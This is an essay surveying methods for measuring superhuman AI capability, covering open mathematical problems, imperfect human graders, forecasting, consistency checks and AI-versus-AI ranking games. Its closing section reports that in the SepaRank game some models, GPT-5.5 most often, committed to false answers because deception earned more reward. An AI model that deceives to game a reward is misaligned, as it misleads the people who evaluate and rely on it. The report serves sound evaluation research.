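Unlike a wrong answer key, such an error often makes a problem easier, since a missing condition can make the conjecture trivially false. Builders should therefore check the formal problems that models solve more carefully than the ones that every model fails. The Lean statements for 50 of the 68 Erdős conjectures came from an existing public collection. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

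The other drawback is that a model must both find a solution and translate it into Lean. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an 18-page proof about unit distances took 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on. A $300 budget would run out long before a model had written that much code. Astra's score of 3% is therefore the share of problems it could both solve and formalise for $300, and the share might be much higher if it didn't have to formalise its solutions.

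The test conditions mattered a great deal. The best model scored only 3% in the controlled test, but within about two months people and machines had solved a quarter of the list. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October. That total includes the five that Astra solved for Epoch AI, and many that were solved at once in OpenAI's October release.

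Epoch AI keeps the solved problems in the benchmark for now, because every model it had tested had a published knowledge cutoff of June 2026 or earlier. For later models, it can drop the problems that someone solved before their cutoff. This prevents copying, but it also leaves only the problems that earlier models and people couldn't solve, so a later model could be stronger and still get a lower score.

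### Open but not hard

A problem may be open only because nobody has spent much time on it. For this reason, Bloom used to object to treating his website of Erdős problems as a benchmark. Many of the problems that AI solved first were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the site made them popular, and the solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao said that models were very good at "scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit".

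Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, tested models on 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. With a spending limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them (30%), at an average of about $10 per success. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence listed no links or references. A single mathematician had proposed 37% of the conjectures. An earlier research team had used a model to choose the set and asked it to leave out famous problems. Most of these conjectures had probably never received much attention, so solving one for $10 is poor evidence of superhuman ability.

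The scores depended heavily on the choice of problems. In similar test set-ups, both using Lean, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a random sample of the sequence conjectures with a limit of $200 each, but none of Bloom's 68 problems with a limit of $300. A headline could accurately have said that the model solved 44% of open problems or 0%, depending on which set it referred to.

AI has also solved harder problems. Bloom singles out the unit distance conjecture and two more Erdős problems that AI had solved before he made his list. All three were famous in their fields, and mathematicians had published many papers and partial results on them. He calls their solution a "watershed moment" for AI in mathematical research. He estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard by August 2026.

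Even if mathematicians have worked on a problem for decades, it may not need a deep idea. Problem 548 in the table, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, dates from 1962. Mathematicians had proved many special cases before Astra proved the whole conjecture with a counting argument. Bloom and Adamczewski summarise the proof in one paragraph and call it "surprisingly short and elegant". The proof is easy to follow but was hard to find, as sixty years of work show, so its length doesn't indicate how long a person would have needed to think of it.

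### Problems solved in private

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a project run by mathematicians, avoids some of this uncertainty by using problems that its contributors have already solved but not published. It began with ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time so that models had nothing to copy.

The first batch was an informal experiment open to anyone. For the second, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and had experts referee the solutions (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). At least one system earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. For the third batch, in October 2026, each system had 24 hours and no human input. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for a total of $36, and ProofCouncil, a harness built on the same model, solved nine for $1,888 (First Proof, 2026). Each of the ten was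 solved by at least one system.

Astra's 70% here is compatible with its 3% on the Erdős problems because the tests differ. First Proof chose problems with human solutions of at most 12 pages, and experts graded ordinary written proofs, so the model didn't need to use Lean. More importantly, somebody had already solved each problem. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of the first ten had been open for years before their authors solved them, so some were hard even for specialists.

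A known solution also makes failures easier to interpret. If a model fails to solve one of Bloom's conjectures, the problem may be too hard for everyone, or even impossible to settle from the usual axioms, but mathematicians have already solved the First Proof problems. In First Proof's third batch, a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none of the ten problems, which is good evidence that it was less capable at this kind of problem than the people who set them.

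First Proof can't show that a model is better than every person at any one problem, because at least one person has solved each. It also lacks a full human baseline, because contributors had time to choose a promising question and work on it, and nobody has measured how other specialists would do on the same ten problems in 24 hours. As with the exam in a hundred fields, a model that solves nine of the ten may outscore every individual, but the contributors as a group would score 100%.

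### The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP

Open problems range from neglected to famous, and the Riemann hypothesis is at the famous end. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. If true, it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Yates (2026) recounts in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 160 years and that the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof. A lack of interest therefore can't explain why it went unproved for so long.

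On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Independent mathematicians confirmed the 17-million-line Lean proof with several proof checkers the next day, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library, and the organisation that develops Lean also endorsed the result. Their endorsements matter because a proof checker confirms the steps, but people have to confirm that the Lean statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.

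Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a number computed from a square grid of numbers in the same way as the determinant but without the minus signs. There are fast ways to compute the determinant, but the proofs show that any method of computing the permanent by addition and multiplication needs a number of steps that grows faster than every fixed power of the grid's size.

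These proofs are the clearest cases so far of AI helping to do what no person or group had done, so they cannot be placed on a scale that rates problems by how few people can solve them. They are much better evidence of depth than proofs of thousands of neglected conjectures would be, because so many able people had tried to solve these problems.

The Riemann proof is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than the five Erdős solutions, for which Epoch AI controlled the conditions and nobody guided the model. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, by his own account, Alpöge steered the search, starting in a simpler setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Epoch AI's "human + AI" label seems to fit this proof better than "AI".

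djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, goes further and argues that AI systems have become superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. Individual proofs can't establish such a general claim, since it concerns how often machines succeed compared with people. Bloom's list provides a rough test because he closed it before most of the solutions appeared. Suppose mathematicians without AI would have solved ten of the 68 conjectures a year. This is a generous assumption, as it would have cleared the list in about seven years, and many of the conjectures have been open for decades. They would then have solved about two in the two months it took for 17 to fall.

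Such a large difference is strong evidence that AI has greatly sped up the solving of well-known, clearly stated problems. It is somewhat weaker evidence about AI working alone, because Epoch AI's total of 17 includes solutions by anyone and OpenAI has not disclosed all of its prompts. The other 51 conjectures were still open at the end of October, so "superhuman" here means solving more problems than people do, not being able to solve any given problem.

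The claim also covers only part of mathematics. Bloom and Adamczewski point out that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it. A test made of open problems has to supply those statements, so a model could solve every item without deciding which questions are worth asking.

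## Judging answers that no person could have written

A proof checker can accept an argument that no mathematician would have found, but most fields have no such tool. Benchmark builders in those fields usually ask experts to grade the answers. This works until the system becomes better than the experts, who will then mark some of its correct answers wrong because they look like mistakes.

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim uses chess to illustrate the problem. In 1970 a researcher could have asked grandmasters to grade a program's moves, and for decades the grades would have ranked programs roughly by strength. By the late 1990s this method would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters play aren't always the ones that win. About a decade later every engine was better than the best people, and human grades would have been meaningless. Researchers can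 still compare chess engines by having them play one another.

Medicine has no such contest. Manheim's other example is an AI system that detects a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one. If doctors' readings are the answer key, the correct detection counts as a false alarm and lowers the system's score.

### The algebra of an imperfect grader

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a formula for this effect, which goes back to a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an unreliable screening test. Here θ is the share of a system's answers that are truly right, not an ability as before. Graders accept a share s of the right answers and a share α of the wrong ones. The observed score is

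r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

The first term counts right answers that the graders accept, and the second counts wrong answers that they accept. A problem arises when s differs between systems, as in this invented case.

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy (θ) | 70% | 90% |
| Right answers accepted (s) | 95% | 70% |
| Wrong answers accepted (α) | 10% | 10% |
| Observed score (r) | 69.5% | 64% |

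The newer system is right far more often but scores 5.5 points lower, because the graders don't recognise many of its best answers as correct. It would score higher than the older system only if they accepted more than about 76% of its correct answers. Even a perfect system would score 70% with these graders.

If s and α are known, the formula can be turned round to give the true accuracy:

θ = (r − α)/(s − α)

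For the newer system this is 0.54/0.60, or 90%. But a builder who used the s measured on the older system would divide by 0.85 instead, get 63.5%, and rank the two systems in the wrong order. Measuring s for the newer system requires a sample of its answers that are known to be right, and the graders can't supply one. If α is 10% and s is unknown, an observed score of 64% is compatible with any true accuracy from 60% to 100%. Grading more answers or hiring more graders with the same blind spots won't narrow that range.

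Model judges have the same weakness. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to questions whose correct answers were known. On questions with pictures, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so a ten-point rise in true accuracy would raise the observed score by only 4.4 points.

The best reply to Manheim is that people can often recognise an answer they could not have produced. A grandmaster who rejects a move may accept it after seeing the next ten moves. Mathematicians could easily follow the proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which they had failed to find for sixty years. Explanations therefore raise s, the share of right answers that graders accept. They may also raise α, the share of wrong answers accepted, because a capable system can argue well for a wrong answer. If explanations raised s to 90% and α to 50%, a system that was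 right half the time would score 70%. A builder who lets systems explain themselves should include some well-argued wrong answers to see how many the graders accept.

### Cancers that radiologists missed

Manheim's cancer example resembles real cases. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* examined 120 breast cancers that doctors in Norway had diagnosed between screening rounds. An AI system had given all 120 earlier screening images its highest risk score and had marked the right place on 93 of them. Radiologists then reviewed the images and still classed 37 of those 93 as true negatives, so an answer key based on their reading would have counted the AI's correct marks as errors.

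It can take several years for a diagnosis to confirm an AI model's answer. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, one AI model correctly marked 26 images taken four years before diagnosis, and another correctly marked 27. Radiologists classed 89% of each group as negative or as showing only a minimal, non-specific sign.

These figures cover only women who developed cancer. A system that flagged every image would have flagged all of these women's images too, so a fair test must also count the flags on women who stayed healthy. A later cancer also doesn't always mean that the earlier flag was correct. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* looked at 18 cancers that appeared after a negative screening. The tool gave ten of the images an intermediate or high risk score, but it marked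 the cancer in only three of them and a different part of the breast in the other seven.

### Waiting for the outcome

A benchmark builder who is willing to wait can check answers against later events instead of relying on human graders. Soundappan (2026), in *Routine CT scans show steeper fat loss years before pancreatic cancer diagnosis*, reports that an AI model flagged pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis with two to three times the sensitivity of expert radiologists. Nobody could have established this on the day of the scan, because the diagnoses came years later.

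An outcome can settle only the claim it tests. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which an AI system separated scans with and without cancer better than a pool of 68 radiologists (0.92 against 0.88, where guessing scores 0.5). The review found no study showing that using such systems helps patients live longer, and finding that out would take years more.

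Some answers can't be judged by their outcomes because nobody will act on them. If an AI system recommends a treatment that doctors consider harmful, they will refuse to give it, and nobody will learn whether it would have worked. Only a trial could show that, and few ethics boards would approve one for a treatment that every expert thinks is dangerous.

Accident rates have the opposite problem, because the outcomes are clear but rare. If human drivers had one serious crash every 10 million miles, then by the rule of 3/n, a driverless fleet would have to drive 30 million miles without one to rule out the same rate. To show it was ten times safer, it would need at least 300 million. Manheim accepts that driverless cars are already safer than people, but doubts that we could tell slightly superhuman driving from strongly superhuman driving, partly because the cars must obey speed limits set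 for human drivers.

Judging a forecaster requires many outcomes because luck affects each one. Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). If every event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 70% will beat one who always says 60% by 0.01 on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The better forecaster's expected lead therefore reaches two standard errors after about 340 independent questions.

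ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects questions on this scale. A system must wait 50 days to appear on its main leaderboard. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions.

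Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this frozen baseline and adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. Both points are fair, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. *Not So Fast* also reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices the model was shown. Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or machine, had beaten those prices after a correction for the number of tests. A program that repeated the market price would have been very hard to beat, so a high score on these questions is poor evidence of independent judgement.

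Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the frozen baseline by having people and AI systems compete in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain, though four of the professionals ranked above every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The two sides are now close on questions that resolve within months, but a test of ten-year forecasts would take ten years, by which time the models would be obsolete.

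### Checking answers against one another

A benchmark builder who can't wait to learn the right answers can check a model's answers for contradictions. If a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election and a 70% chance of losing it, at least one of those answers is wrong, whoever wins. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this test for systems that are better than their judges.

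"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" first tests Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any person. The engine rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should stay the same. The rating changed by more than 0.5 in about 180 of 200,000 such positions. In another test, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move it had recommended. Increasing the amount of search eightfold reduced the failures only by a factor of three to seven.

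The language models of the time did much worse. In 11% of cases, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5 denied bail but granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

Failing a consistency check isn't evidence that a system is below human level, because the chess engine Leela contradicts itself and still beats every human player. Passing is weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster who answers 50% to every question will never contradict themselves about an event and its opposite, but their forecasts will be useless.

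In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) later measured how closely consistency tracks accuracy. They ran ten checks on forecasters built from various language models. On one set of questions, accuracy had a correlation of 0.92 with consistency about conditional probabilities but only 0.14 with consistency about "A or B". When they adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment but not reliably more accurate. A developer who trained a model to pass such checks could therefore make them a less useful measure of accuracy. The researchers also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which will show whether consistency predicted accuracy over a longer period.

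*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) combines many checks into one number. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, and one exists whenever a forecaster's probabilities contradict each other. In one case, a model gave 40% and 38.33% probabilities to two separate ranges of a stock's return, but 81.67% to the two ranges combined. A gambler could buy a bet on each range, sell a bet on the combined range, and gain 3.3 cents per dollar of payout in every outcome.

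Across 15 models, the ones with smaller contradictions tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But Andrews and Sarkar state that "coherence is not accuracy". A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% is perfectly coherent but wrong. Contradictions also grew when the researchers added an irrelevant remark to the prompt, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%.

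Consistency is even less useful for deciding whether a particular answer is right. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions in several versions, for example with the options reordered or the wording changed. About 93% of the right answers were highly consistent across versions, but so were 60% of the wrong ones. Right answers were therefore only about 1.5 times as likely as wrong ones to be consistent. Inconsistency is more informative, because wrong answers were about 5 times as likely as right ones to be inconsistent.

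Asking a second model didn't remove the problem. The two models shared 159 consistent errors, when about 45 would be expected if they failed independently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a similarly weak link outside finance, where the correlation between a model's agreement with itself and its correctness never exceeded 0.6.

### When the input may not contain the answer

Some questions have a clear answer that can be observed right away, but nobody knows whether it can be predicted from the information given. *DiceBench*, from the AI consultancy becose, is a small example. Each item is a video of a rolling die, cut off half a second before the die comes to rest, and the task is to predict the number it will show. There are 100 private videos and ten public ones. On the public videos, GPT-4o was right 33% of the time and people 27%, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

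Ten videos are far too few to show that either can predict dice. Someone who gave the same number every time would get at least three of the ten right about 22% of the time, and repeating the attempts wouldn't remove that luck. becose acknowledges that the sample is small and that a preference for certain numbers might explain the results.

A larger sample would still not show the highest score possible from the videos. becose requires each item to contain enough information to beat guessing, but also expresses the belief that the videos contain everything needed to predict the result, which is a much stronger condition. The videos come from a handheld phone, and the models receive 24 frames per second, which may be too coarse to determine the last few bounces. A score of 33% would be nearly perfect if the best possible predictor could reach only 35%, but poor if it could reach 95%. A system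 that reliably beat guessing would prove that the videos contain some information about the result, but a score of 17% would leave it unclear whether the system was weak or the task impossible.

A benchmark builder could learn more by simulating the dice, so that their motion is known exactly, and calculating how well anyone could predict the result from the frames. Nobody can do this for real cancers or elections. A scan taken four years before a diagnosis may contain no trace of the tumour, and even an ideal forecaster will be wrong about some elections.

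### Letting the machine set the exam

*Measuring ASI* (2026) proposes having an AI system write questions that experts can't answer but whose answers they can easily check. The graders then don't need to be as able as the system. However, the system could use tricks to write such questions, since anyone can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors. The essay therefore adds a rule that the system must be able to solve its own questions without the answer key.

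In an informal trial, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a puzzle in which people had to find a particular 20-word sentence from its initial letters and two numerical totals. The puzzle is hard mainly because the model chose the sentence in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a list of words that supposedly followed a hidden rule, but when it checked the list, the rule failed on the first word. Stronger models could surely do better, but the method would still work only in fields where people can check an answer easily.

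### Cheap, slow and missing checks

How far anyone can support a claim of superhuman ability depends on the kind of checking a field allows.

| Checking | Examples | What can support a superhuman claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Formal proofs, factoring, board games, making a program faster | Results that anyone can verify, set against people's results on the same tasks |
| Slow | Forecasts, diagnoses, road safety, medical treatments | Enough outcomes, with people tested on the same cases |
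| None | Fair sentencing, philosophical arguments, one-off policy advice | At most, that qualified judges prefer the system's answers |

How far an answer can be checked varies within professions as well as between them. In law, a clerk can check in a minute whether a case cited in a brief exists, but no later event will show whether a criminal's sentence was just. A bail decision can be partly checked, because a court can see whether a released suspect reoffends but not what a jailed suspect would have done if released.

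Where answers are easy to check, other people can confirm a result within days, as independent mathematicians did with the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its announcement. Where checking is slow, the evidence usually concerns a model that its developer has since replaced, so a claim about the current model also assumes that it is at least as good as the old one. Where there is no check, judges can still catch obvious mistakes, and a system that makes many of them is clearly not superhuman. But once its answers are about as good as the judges' own, their marks cannot show whether it has surpassed them. Success in mathematics doesn't settle the question, because a system that proves theorems beyond any mathematician may or may not give better policy advice than any minister.

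## Ranking AI systems against each other

When people can no longer judge the work of AI systems, researchers can still compare the systems through contests whose rules determine the winner. In a game between two chess engines, for example, the rules determine the result even if no spectator understood the moves. The resulting ranking can show that one system is better than another without showing how either compares with people.

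### From wins to ratings

Researchers often turn contest results into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a single strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, A beats B with probability a/(a + b). Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, put these strengths on a logarithmic scale. A's chance of winning is then

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is A's rating minus B's. This is the curve from item response theory, with an opponent in place of the item.

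| Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

If A wins 30 of 40 games against B, the odds are 3 to 1 and A's lead is 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191 points. If B does equally well against C, A is 382 points above C. The formula then predicts that A would win 90% of games against C, even if the two have never played each other.

That prediction fails if one number can't describe a competitor. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time, the best fit gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every game.

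Adding the same number to every rating doesn't change the predicted results, and the same is true of the scales built from benchmark scores. A, B and C could get the same results against each other whether all three were beginners or all three could beat every grandmaster. To put them on the human scale, at least one of them has to play people. If B scores 50% against people rated 2500, then B is rated 2500, A 2691 and C 2309.

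### Chess after people stopped winning

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in 1997. The last known human win against a leading engine under normal tournament conditions came in November 2005. A year later, Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, by 4 to 2 in the last major human-machine match. That score corresponds to a lead of about 120 Elo points, though six games are too few to measure the lead well. Most evidence of how much engines have improved since then comes from games between engines.

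The Swedish Chess Computer Association had been rating engines this way since the 1980s, and it repeatedly found that its ratings were too high compared with people's. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page lists six cuts to the ratings between 1985 and 1989, totaling about 180 points, and another of 100 points in 2000.

Estimates of engine strength still differed after the last cut. In 2003 ChessBase reported that the engine Shredder had reached 2810 on the Swedish list. In *Computers vs computers and humans*, the statistician Sonas (2003) estimated its strength at only 2700 to 2720 after taking its games against people into account. Differences in hardware may explain part of the gap. Sonas found that a game against a person was twice as informative about an engine's strength as a game against another engine. He had ranked the engine Brutus fifth when it had played no games against rated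 people, and he moved it up to second after it scored 9 out of 11 in a grandmaster tournament.

Games against people didn't produce consistent ratings either. Shredder scored 8.5 out of 10 in each of two tournaments in Argentina, which by the Elo formula is about 300 points better than its opponents. Its performance rating was therefore 2740 in one tournament but 2620 in the other, where its opponents were rated 120 points lower. Sonas found signs of a general pattern in which the strongest engines did worse than expected against people rated more than 100 points below them and better than expected against players rated above 2600.

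Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, a post on a computer chess forum, argued that games between engines exaggerate the differences between them. Engines of the time were all good at short tactics and poor at strategy, so a small advantage in tactics decided many games between them but mattered less against a person. Tomic suggested replacing the 400 in the formula with a value between 200 and 300 for games between engines, then using games against people to find the right value. The post includes no measurements, but its argument would explain why subtracting the same number from every rating didn't solve the problem.

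The choice of this number matters a lot for ratings far above the human range. In September 2008 the Swedish list rated the engine Deep Rybka 3 at 3238. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. At face value, the engine would score about 89% against Carlsen at his best. But suppose games against people had fixed the scale only up to 2800, and the right number for engine games was 250. The engine's 438 points above 2800 would then shrink to 274, and its expected score would fall to about 75%.

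Handicap games offer another way to measure chess engines' lead over people. In 2008 Rybka beat the grandmaster Vadim Milov 1½ to ½ in two ordinary games but lost 2½ to 1½ when it gave up a rook for a minor piece. In 2020 the engine Komodo started each game a knight down against the grandmaster David Smerdon and lost 5 to 1. If both sides can win, the score is informative again and shows how large an advantage a person needs. Benchmark builders could do something similar by giving people more time, better tools or teammates until they match a model.

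### Questions written by the models

Most tasks don't have a winner built into the rules. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, propose a method for tasks that people may be unable to set or mark. They describe a "post-comprehension regime", in which existing benchmarks can no longer measure significant progress in the best models and at least one of four conditions holds:

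1. People can't reliably write questions that are hard enough.
2. There is no trusted answer key, because people can't practically check even an answer that a model proposes.
3. People can't evaluate a whole answer.
4. Difficulty labels lose their meaning, because people can't tell a hard question from an ambiguous or badly posed one.

Critique-Resilient Benchmarking relies on the fact that a person can often check a specific error without understanding the whole answer. In one example, a model answering a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces mislabeled the Hilbert–Schmidt norm as the "trace norm". A judge can verify this error by looking up the two definitions, without checking the rest of the proof.

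The method works as follows:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer.
2. Every other model looks for an error in that answer or a flaw in the question. If judges uphold a single objection, the question is out.
3. Another model answers the question. If it gives up, the question's author wins.
4. The author either accepts the answer, which gives the answering model the win, or points to a specific error or a missing step.
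5. The two models may debate the objection for up to five turns each. A panel of other models then votes, and people decide if the panel is not unanimous.
6. The author wins if the objection stands, and the answering model wins if it fails. The method discards the result if nobody can settle the dispute.

A version of the Bradley–Terry model then estimates two strengths for each AI model. The chance that an answer survives is

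P = 1/(1 + exp(−(β − α − δ)))

where β is the answering model's strength at solving, α is the author's strength at setting questions, and δ is how much harder this question is than the author's usual ones. With β = 2, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the answer survives 73% of the time. The difficulty of a question comes from the results, so nobody has to judge it in advance.

The number α combines two skills, writing hard questions and finding errors in answers. Marro and colleagues considered scoring them separately, but found that the results couldn't support it. When an answer survives, the win doesn't show whether the question was easy or its author missed a mistake.

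### Results on eight models

Marro and colleagues tested the method on eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model had to write one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven tried to answer it. GPT-3.5 wrote a valid question in only 8 areas, even with five attempts at each, whereas the four strongest models did so in all 44. Removing the faulty questions left 1,897 of the 2,464 pairings of a question with a model answering it.

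GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale were the top group at solving. Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4 and GPT-4o came next, and GPT-3.5 was last. Ratings based on some of the questions predicted 92% of the results on the others, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common result.

The ratings also had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three mathematics contests. The four strongest models scored above 80% on every contest, and the other four scored below 30%. A method that separated these two groups but ordered the models within each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.76. This is good evidence that the method can tell strong models from weak ones, but only slight evidence that it can rank the strongest models.

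The method needed little human work for its size. The question writers challenged 618 answers, and the panels settled all but 44 of these disputes. Those 44 went to human judges with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science, who spent about 90 hours on their part.

To test whether judges can be weaker than the models they judge, Marro and colleagues replaced the human judges with each of the eight models in turn. The models' ranking as solvers either stayed the same or changed by about one swap between adjacent models. But people had decided so few disputes that different verdicts could hardly have changed the ranking. GPT-3.5 was also unreliable in at least one dispute, about the trace norm, where it voted for the answer while explaining that the objection was valid.

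A separate check supports the idea that finding errors is easier than avoiding them. When the stronger model GPT-5.4 was used as the standard, GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly but judged 95% of critiques correctly. GPT-5.4 may share some of the other models' mistakes, since it is also a model.

### Correct until somebody objects

In this method, an answer counts as correct if no critic points out an error that the judges accept. The result therefore depends on the critics, the judges and the time they have, and an answer that counts as correct today may fail when a better critic reads it. Marro and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because they can run stronger critics on the old questions and update the ratings without writing a new test.

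They also looked for wrong answers that had survived. Of 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, 160 (4.2%) contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. This is encouraging, though comparing answers this way can't reveal a mistake that both models make.

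A correct answer can also lose, because the author of the question wins if judges agree that the answer leaves out too many steps to check. This rule stops models from hiding errors in vague arguments, but it means a brilliant solution counts as a failure if the judges can't follow it. The rating therefore measures both solving and explaining, much as human grades do when graders fail to recognise a better answer.

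The experiment used problems that people can still understand. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, posed a problem that asked for the singular points and genus of a plane curve, a standard exercise for graduate students. It is uncertain whether short, checkable errors will be as easy to find in work that no mathematician understands. Outside mathematics and programming, many bad answers contain no such error, since even a poor policy recommendation can consist entirely of true statements.

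People acted only as judges, so they have no ratings. If mathematicians had answered the same questions under the same rules, they would have β estimates too, and readers could have compared those with GPT-5.2's.

### A game without a judge

Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, try to do without any judges. In their game SepaRank, one model writes a yes-or-no question and secretly commits to an answer. The other models, called solvers, each report a probability that the committed answer is "yes". The game rewards the question writer for spreading the solvers' probabilities apart and each solver for predicting the committed answer.

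If five solvers report probabilities of 90%, 90%, 90%, 20% and 10%, the variance is 0.136, and the author earns a good reward. Solvers lose points according to the Brier score. If the committed answer is "yes", a solver that reports 90% loses 0.01 points and one that reports 10% loses 0.81. Each model's total combines its results as author and as solver, measured against the other players' results.

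The reward for spread in the solvers' answers is meant to discourage questions that depend on secrets. If the author asks whether a number it has secretly chosen is even, every sensible solver will say 50%, so the variance and the author's reward will both be zero.

An author could still widen the gap between solvers by making a task longer. If one solver is 99% sure of each step in a calculation and another is 95% sure, their confidence that all the steps are right falls to 61% and 8% over 50 steps. Han and colleagues accept that this may be a legitimate way to make a question harder, and no model did it in their trial. Longer tasks of this kind would mostly reward accuracy over many simple steps rather than depth.

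In the trial, 11 models from five companies played ten games of 20 rounds each. In one version, models acting as authors wrote short Python programs, and solvers had to predict the output. In the other, they wrote questions in plain English, such as whether France shares a land border with Brazil, which it does through French Guiana. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both versions, and GPT-4o mini came last.

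The game's scores agreed well with those from ordinary benchmarks, even though it has no answer key and no judge. The correlation was 0.94 with an average of several benchmarks, 0.91 with GPQA Diamond and 0.90 with Humanity's Last Exam, but only 0.70 with AIME, a mathematics contest. The models ranged widely in ability, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5, which makes a high correlation easier to get, and the ratings had wide margins of error. To save money, the trial ran the models with little or no reasoning, so it didn't test them at their best.

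### When lying pays

The game scores solvers against the answer the author committed to, which may be false. In the version with programs, authors committed to the program's real output 87% of the time. False commitments earned 2.4 times as much reward as true ones, perhaps because some solvers worked out the program's output while others answered as if the commitment were false. GPT-5.5, the winner, made false commitments most often, and it switched between true and false ones on the same kind of program.

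Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than expected in this version. Its commitments were honest 97.5% of the time, and 92% of its programs contained comments, many of which explained the calculation to the solvers. This lowered its score, although a programmer would want clear and honest code from a model.

False commitments also changed what the solvers had to predict. In another experiment, solvers could see who had written each question. One author had earlier asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no", so Qwen 3.7-Max decided to report 50% to limit its possible loss. Another author kept asking whether the year was 2025 and committing to "yes", so Kimi K2.7 reported 100%, whatever the real date. Both reports made sense in the game, but they show skill at predicting an opponent rather than knowledge of arithmetic or the calendar.

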